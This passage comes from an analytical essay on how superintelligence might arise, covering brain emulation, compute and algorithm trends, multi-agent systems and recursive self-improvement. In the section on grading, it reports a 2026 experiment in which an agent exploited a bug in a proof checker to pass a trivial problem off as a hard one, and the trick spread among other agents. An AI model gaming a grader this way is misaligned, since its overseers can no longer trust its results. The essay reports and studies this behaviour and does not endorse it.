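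The third stage, simulation, looks easiest if simple models of neurons are good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14 arithmetic operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip is fast enough for this but doesn't have enough memory. Scaling their memory estimate up to the number of neurons in a human brain gives roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the combined memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. The largest AI data centres have many more chips than that. But the chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough, and a model that tracked individual molecules could need vastly more computing power.

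Unlike the other human routes, emulation could lead all the way to superintelligence if it succeeded. The first emulation would be no cleverer than the person whose brain it copied, and might run more slowly. But its owners could give it faster hardware, make thousands of copies and try changes that surgeons could not make to a living brain. An emulated physicist who thought a thousand times faster than a living one would be a speed superintelligence, and a well-organised team of such physicists might outperform a whole research field.

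Enhanced or copied human brains are very unlikely to become superintelligent before AI gets there by other means, if AI can. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Recordings of neural activity have improved about a hundredfold since 2008. By comparison, if algorithms improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that progress alone would make AI a hundred times more efficient in a little over four years. Emulation researchers also rely on AI to trace neurons and fit their models, so a sudden acceleration in brain emulation would most likely come from AI systems that were already doing much of the science.

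## Could AI get there through more computing power, new methods or large groups of agents?

In 1998, Bostrom made a case that machine superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, based largely on the rapid growth in computer speed. He estimated how much computation a human brain performs and worked out when supercomputers would match it.

His upper estimate multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, for a total of roughly 10^17 operations a second. The lower estimate, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated how much computation a robot needs to do what the retina does, such as detecting edges, and scaled that up to a whole brain. The lower figure assumes that engineers could replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something much simpler. This is plausible because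 many neurons often fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise.

The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate of 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and the upper estimate of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate by October 2005, and Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the upper one in 2018.

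His predictions about software were less accurate. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how brains learn for programmers to copy the basic principles. He also doubted backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. He thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons and needed detailed corrections that are rarely available in the real world. But in 2012 AlexNet, a network with about 650,000 artificial neurons trained with backpropagation, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers have used the same method for nearly every leading model since. Ordinary text provides the detailed corrections, because a model's prediction of the next word can be compared with the actual word.

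Bostrom was more accurate in expecting a few general learning rules to achieve a lot. He cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and the cortex became sensitive to visual features. Similarly, one type of neural network can now learn to handle text, images and sound.

However, matching the brain's speed did not produce human-level AI. Even at the upper estimate of its speed, a brain would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the 2025 Senate bill. Companies now use that much computation to train a single model, but Genewein and colleagues still list learning on the job and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's systems. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

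### Does effective compute grow tenfold a year?

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from growth trends rather than using an estimate of the brain's computing power as a target. They use "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method needs only a third of the operations to train an equally good model, a company's effective compute triples even if it buys no new chips.

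By one estimate, each year chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, or 10 after rounding down. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. Companies could then run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

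Readers can check the hardware figures against *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of statistics from the research group Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 1.49× |
| Spending on chips | 2.5× | About 1.7× across the industry, by the calculation below |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | Best guess 10×, probably between 2× and 50× |

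Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. This matches the figure for spending, but it already includes the improvement in chips. Dividing it by 1.49 to remove that improvement leaves spending growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute across the industry would then grow about 7.5-fold a year, or roughly 560 million-fold over ten years instead of 10 billion-fold.

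The leading companies are growing faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, the largest training runs can keep growing that fast only by using an ever larger share of the chips.

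Algorithmic progress is by far the most uncertain factor. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho made clear that his numbers were rough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measured by how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less computation. If physical computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, Ho's range implies that effective compute grows 5-fold to 125-fold a year.

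The factors may not be independent either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, and examines where the gains came from. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 operations. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, attributes most of the decade's gains to innovations like this one, which help more as training runs get larger.

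If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from building bigger models, and it would shrink if companies stopped building them. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the researchers ran experiments of at most about 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

### From computing power to ability

Even if the growth rate of effective compute were known precisely, it would still be unclear how fast AI systems become more capable. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, ability would rise by one step a year if each equal step took ten times as much effective compute as the last. If ability rose in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or anything in between.

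Chess shows the limits of raw computation. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need about 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. If available computation grew tenfold a year, that would take about eighteen months. Strong chess programs instead learn which moves they can ignore. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues expect continued progress to need better ideas as well as more chips.

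Scaling up language models predictably lowers their error at predicting text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that using ten times as much computation lowered this error by about a tenth. It is hard to say what this means for practical work, where gradual improvement at individual steps can look like a sudden leap on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of such tasks. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%.

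Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computation used in training grew exponentially. That fits the picture of one step a year, but practical effects need not grow linearly just because the index does. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September 2026. At the same rate, the best model would score about 306 ten years later, and nobody knows whether such a model could outperform a research field.

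### Extending today's methods or replacing them

Developers currently train a large transformer to predict human-made data, refine it with examples and rewards, and then freeze its internal settings before release. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method will not produce even AGI without additions.

Many researchers are already working on the additions. Continual learning would let a model retain what it learns on the job, as a new employee does. A longer memory would let it follow a project for months. This takes a lot of computation in a standard transformer, which compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Designs such as Mamba avoid this, and a model can also look up information in an external store. World models, which are learned simulations of how an environment behaves, would let a system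 try out a plan before acting.

All of these extend the existing approach. A replacement could be, for example, brain-inspired chips with neurons that communicate in brief spikes, or a system that learns from rewards from the start instead of first learning to predict text. Such a change could greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs, but it could also fail.

Forecasters can extrapolate the size of training runs because they have years of data. They have no such data for inventions nobody has made, and anyone who could describe one in enough detail to predict when it will arrive would already have done much of the inventing. Bostrom's forecast, for example, was right about hardware for two decades, but he misjudged a training method that already existed.

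New methods that extend the current approach may matter as much as those that replace it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, still use transformers and the usual training. Yet the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Genewein and colleagues also argue that the mathematics of AIXI gives some support to the current approach, because AIXI also combines a very general predictor with planning. They call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

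### Three ways to organise many agents

If individual systems stopped improving near the human level, companies could still run more of them, including as groups of AI agents that work together. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code.

The most familiar arrangement is central orchestration, in which one agent divides up a job, assigns the parts and checks the results. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person cannot read reports from 10,000 employees. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might talk to every one of them, in a fairly literal sense.

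Agents could also coordinate through a market. An agent that needed a translation could invite bids and pay the best bidder. Prices would direct effort to where others valued it most, without any agent having to understand the whole system.

Finally, a group may be so well integrated that it becomes an agent itself, with judgements that differ from its members'. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how this can happen. Suppose three agents run a company that launches a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One thinks the product is both, one thinks it is safe but not profitable, and one thinks it is profitable but not safe. Two of the three therefore think it is safe, and two think it is profitable. If they vote on each question separately, the company launches the product, even though two of them would have voted against the launch.

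In 1998, Bostrom gave holding a real-time conversation as an example of something the scientific community does worse than a single brain. A research community of AI agents might answer questions as quickly as a person does, and so avoid that weakness.

### When do more agents help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent group in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a centrally coordinated group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, an increase that would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

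Groups of agents lose information because each agent has to compress what it knows into messages. They also spread mistakes. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding more agents tended to make the results worse.

Later work supports this mixed picture. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes tests with simulated customers in which one agent was the better choice at every level of ability, at a fraction of the cost. Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so a group cannot divide the job in advance. The result depends somewhat on the set-up, since changing the simulated customer turned one tie into a 10-point lead for the group. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) summarises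 research on software development in which adding agents stopped helping or made results worse, because the agents repeated one another's work and spent more effort on coordination.

These experiments are a harsh test of this route to superintelligence. Kim and colleagues held the total amount of computation fixed, so each agent in a larger group got less, whereas the proposal is to add agents and computing power together. A single agent also nearly always fails at the problems that would demonstrate superintelligence, so its success rate on them is far below the 45% threshold. Many current groups consist of ordinary models with clever instructions, but Epoch AI expects developers to train future agents to work together.

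Similarity between agents may prove harder to overcome. If 101 agents each answer 60% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that all fail on the same questions, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

### Would millions of human-level systems be enough?

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones. They find it hard to argue that these systems together would not amount to ASI, even if no single one were a genius.

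A million AI systems thinking at 100 times human speed would do 100 million person-years of thinking in one year. The smallest expert group in DeepMind's definition of ASI does 100,000 person-years in ten years, so the AI systems would do a thousand times as much work in a tenth of the time.

But more workers help only if they can do the job. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median human, and a million median adults would not discover much quantum physics. So besides numbers and speed, the argument needs systems that are already experts or can become experts by studying. That assumption is reasonable, since today's models already have expert knowledge in many fields.

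Some work also cannot be divided. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. Trammell also doubts that many identical geniuses would be as useful as different ones. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

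On the other hand, Trammell expects machines to be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because new copies don't need years of education, and thinks developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. The claim that millions of AGIs would be an ASI is therefore strongest for work that can be split into many checkable parts, such as searching for flaws in software. It is weaker when extended to "virtually all" tasks, as the definition requires.

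### Running out of data, and of ways to grade

Larger models need more data, and developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade. They cannot simply replace it with model-written text, because models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse.

They can, however, use extra computation to find better answers and then train the next model on those. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go this way: it searched for strong moves, then learned to find them with less search. Ho thinks that better data, including text written by AI, may account for most of the recent progress in AI software. A lack of data therefore seems more likely to delay progress than to stop it, at least in fields where a computer can check whether an answer is good.

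In other fields, the difficulty is grading the AI's work. A program can check a chess result or a formal proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a superhuman plan for reforming a country's pensions is better than a good one. Developers can have systems compete against one another, use AI to write new tests, or judge systems by real achievements such as scientific discoveries. But competition works best in games with clear winners, and real achievements take a long time to assess.

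Automatic graders also have flaws, and capable systems find them. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents then protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The protests suggest that AI systems could help supervise one another, but these agents had no way to stop the cheats. Unreliable grading seems the most serious obstacle to training systems far beyond human ability, because more computing power makes a system better at exploiting a bad grader.

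### Who will pay for it, and who might stop it?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate. If spending continued to quadruple each year, the annual rate would exceed $2.5 trillion by late 2029, roughly Italy's annual output. The largest data centres already need almost a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds a year of preparation. That would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

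Growth in spending will therefore probably slow, unless AI earns enormous revenues. Efficiency gains would reduce the effect of this slowdown. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending doesn't grow, so a $1 billion workload would cost less than $1,000 after ten years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling even faster, by a factor of five to ten a year.

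Making copies of existing systems cheaper does not make the systems better. Efficiency might also improve more slowly once spending levelled off, if most past gains came from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. But if companies already had AGI by then, falling costs alone could still give them the millions of copies described above.

Governments or companies might also deliberately slow AI down, for instance after a serious accident. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that there was no natural stopping point where opponents could say "hither but not further", although he thought political resistance might grow as AI approached human level. The American and British bills to ban superintelligence are attempts to set such a stopping point. Genewein and colleagues think that commercial and military rivalry could override these efforts, since a country that stops alone may fall behind. Enforcement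 would be easier if progress required gigawatt data centres, which are hard to hide, than if it came mainly from better algorithms.

### Can AI form concepts that humans never had?

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes an "abstraction barrier" that more chips might not remove. His hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on human work can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. People developed concepts such as force by observing and experimenting, whereas a language model learns them from text that already contains them.

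Lerchner bases this on an argument about consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he holds that computation is not an intrinsic physical process, because a voltage in a chip counts as a 0 or a 1 only if some conscious being has divided a continuous range of voltages into meaningful states. He concludes that running the right program is not enough to make a computer conscious.

Even if he is right about that, a computer might still find a useful new category. A network trained on unlabelled measurements might develop an internal signal for a pattern that no scientist had noticed, and the signal could improve its predictions even if it meant nothing to the network. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, and researchers later extracted some of its ideas and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved related positions better. But chess has fixed rules, so this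 is weaker evidence that a computer could find new concepts for describing nature.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a model trained only on science from before Isaac Newton, which they think would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But no human of that period could have done so either. The theory took more than two centuries of work by many people, so the example compares a single model with the work of a whole civilisation.

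Mathematical results from 2026 are a better test of whether an abstraction barrier limits AI. An OpenAI system proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another AI run produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. If an abstraction barrier exists, it evidently does not keep AI from matching the best humans at proving theorems.

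A defender of the barrier can answer that humans posed all of these questions, in human terms. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas, and transforming the field itself, as relativity did. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements, including new proofs, mostly in the first two.

This answer is too hasty, because an old question can require a new concept. Around 1830, Évariste Galois asked which equations can be solved by a formula with roots. To answer this, he developed the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists have since used for many other purposes. The AI proofs may contain new concepts like this. The best sign would be mathematicians using definitions from the proofs to solve unrelated problems, which could take years with a 60,000-page proof.

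Mathematics also cannot test the part of the hypothesis that concerns observation. A system that invented a new physical concept would have to check it against the world, so the need for experiments could limit its progress even if it formed concepts easily. Just as speeding up a dog's mind would not give it language, adding more systems would not obviously help if none of them could form such concepts.

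Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could discover general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. Developers could test this with a model trained only on writing from before that time, but far less text survives from then than today's models are trained on, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training data.

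## Could AI get there by improving itself?

More chips and more copies of existing systems still leave someone to invent better methods. AI systems could do that work themselves, and the improved systems could then find further improvements. Good's 1965 argument about where this leads has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
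3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design still better ones, and so on.
5. The result is an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps make sense together. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth step is weaker, because the improvements might shrink. Suppose the second machine beats the first by 10 points, the third beats the second by 5, the fourth beats the third by 2.5, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, but none gets 20 points ahead of the first.

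Good's argument also starts with a machine that most definitions already count as a superintelligence. It describes what such a machine would do next, so it gives no reason to think that AI will reach that level.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers starts from a lower level of intelligence in *The Singularity* (2010). By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

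| Premise | Claim | Chalmers's support |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI before long | The brain is a machine, so engineers could emulate it; evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after | People will probably build AI with a method that they can keep improving |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after | Each system can create a more intelligent successor |

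Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His premises could therefore all be true even if nothing happened fast enough to look like an explosion.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain might have the same drawback. Developers can improve a neural network by training it with more data, more computation or a better algorithm, so today's methods fit the premise well.

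Amplification is the hardest premise to support. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system could build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence would increase a thousandfold in about 73 generations. Chalmers suspects that the gains might even grow, because small differences between people can have large effects, as when Alan Turing helped invent the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

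This comparison shows that a gap in ability can matter a lot at one moment in history. It is much weaker evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines, which would be working on the problems the first forty-nine had failed to solve.

Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability improves itself and that other important abilities improve along with it, so it doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. The loop could also fail to improve those other abilities. A program might become superb at writing programs like itself and remain poor at negotiating.

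He allows for several other ways this could fail. There may be little room above the human level, people may never build a system good enough to start the process, or returns may diminish. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a disaster, a lack of resources, a loss of interest, or deliberate prevention.

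A small case shows how other work can largely offset a deliberate restriction on AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons. The computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers increased their work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

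### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by how skilful that effort is. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. While people do the work, optimisation power depends mostly on hiring and budgets. Once the AI does this work, optimisation power rises with the AI's own intelligence, I.

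Suppose that optimisation power equals I, and that I starts at 1 and initially grows at 1 unit a year. Its growth after that depends on recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Growth rate, dI/dt | I after t years | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1) | I | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 22,026 |
| Proportional to intelligence (I) | 1 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11 |
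| Inversely proportional to intelligence (1/I) | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | Infinite after 1 year |

If recalcitrance is constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra ability and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, a system twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, and the equation gives infinite intelligence after exactly one year.

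Small departures from the top row change the result greatly. If recalcitrance falls as any fixed power of intelligence, however small, intelligence reaches infinity in finite time under the equation. Growth never stops if recalcitrance rises as any fixed power, but it is slower than exponential.

In one version Bostrom worked through, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit the bottom row if outside researchers also keep contributing as much effort as the system did at the start.

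No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would begin to matter for AI research. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance could be low around the human level. For instance, a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb whole libraries. But it would gain that knowledge only once, so the example supports a single jump in ability better than a lasting fall in recalcitrance.

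Intelligence is hard to measure, which is also a problem for the equation, so it is safer to apply it to something countable, such as how much research a given set of chips can do.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that this claim is demanding, since even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

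Thorstad also warns against extrapolating a burst of rapid growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and demographers expect it to level off this century. Thorstad concludes that an extraordinary claim about growth needs many excellent reasons rather than a few suggestive ones.

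Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry did far more research, as each unit of research became 18 times less productive. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AIs doing research would face it just as humans do.

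He is probably right, but rising difficulty doesn't necessarily stop the loop. Suppose a software improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, the larger workforce finishes it sooner, and the doublings come faster and faster. If each takes more than twice as much research, each takes longer than the last.

By this test, the history of chips looks different. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold rise in difficulty means each one took only about 14% more research than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, Moore's law would have sped up dramatically. That did not happen because better chips did not design their own successors. The drug figures are even less relevant, since new drugs do not increase the number of people researching drugs.

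The answer depends on how quickly AI software gets harder to improve. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to quantify this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken, if AI does the research |
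|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | 2.8 times as long |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 11% less |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 39% less |

Their central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, ten doublings would take about six times as long as the first one. But the range includes values at which the loop would fizzle out, and r should fall as software approaches its limit. The evidence therefore does not support Thorstad's very low confidence in an explosion, though it is far from showing that one would happen.

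### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is a version of Amdahl's law, which implies that making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. He doubts that every part of an AI system can be improved much. Researchers have worked on search algorithms for decades, for example, and these may already be close to the best possible.

AI research has slow parts. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR gives the example of researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If all of that work is necessary, even free and instant code would at most double their output. OpenAI likewise predicts in its September post that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

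A tenfold increase in speed would still be enormous, though, and people can find ways around a slow step or automate it later. The objection therefore limits how far a loop can go only while the same tasks remain unautomated. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad would need to identify a task that AI will never do well and that researchers cannot avoid.

Physical limits are a more lasting obstacle for hardware. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would avoid much of this, since a better algorithm can run on existing chips within days. Software has limits too, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how close today's programs are to that minimum.

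Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has often brought only roughly linear improvement in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Whether improvement looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A program that gains 400 rating points goes from scoring half the points against its old version to scoring about ten-elevenths. If a later version outscores that one by the same margin, it gains another 400 points. The self-improvement loop depends mainly on whether an improvement makes AI research faster, whatever its effect on a score.

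### Can AI labour replace research compute?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whether a self-improvement loop could run on software alone depends largely on how well more or better thinking can replace experiments.

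Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. A high elasticity means plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased and the supply of chips stayed fixed, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.3 times faster | 30 times | About 250,000 times |
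| 1 | 3.2 times faster | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 times faster | 2 times | 2 times |

In the bottom row, AI researchers can at most double the speed, however many there are, while in the top row a fixed stock of chips hardly limits how much they can increase it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes. When they accounted for the need to run bigger experiments as the best models grow, the two became complements, as in the bottom row. Data on four companies over ten years cannot settle which model is right, and nobody had a vast supply of cheap AI labour in those years.

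Those who expect labour to replace compute point out that a good researcher needs fewer experiments. She can predict some results without a test, notice a bug before it wastes a week of computing, and stop a hopeless run early. But the value of some ideas becomes clear only at large scale. A company that had tested the transformer only on small models would have badly underestimated it.

### How much AI research can AI do?

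According to OpenAI's September post, by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing code to run finished models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

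These are real tasks from a leading laboratory, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks. But researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate could rise as researchers learn what agents do well, or fall if they choose more ambitious tasks, even if the agents don't change. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so its mistakes affect the figures.

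Research requires deciding which experiments to run, as well as completing assigned tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can make those decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts. In each attempt, a person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each person or model had 40 hours on a single advanced chip. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each model and the best human expert needed to reach a given score.

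Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about $282, against $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Better choices get more research out of each chip-hour, so this is direct evidence that AI labour can replace some research compute.

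The models' final scores showed no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So recent models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is still improving at the old rate.

The problems were also unusual in that every attempt got a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for people or machines to come up with something new.

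Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem, so their test does not cover choosing what to work on. Two other studies suggest that AI is weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both studies treat human judgement as the correct answer, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also have scored badly.

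### Is progress at Anthropic twice as fast?

None of this shows how much faster AI as a whole improves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use.

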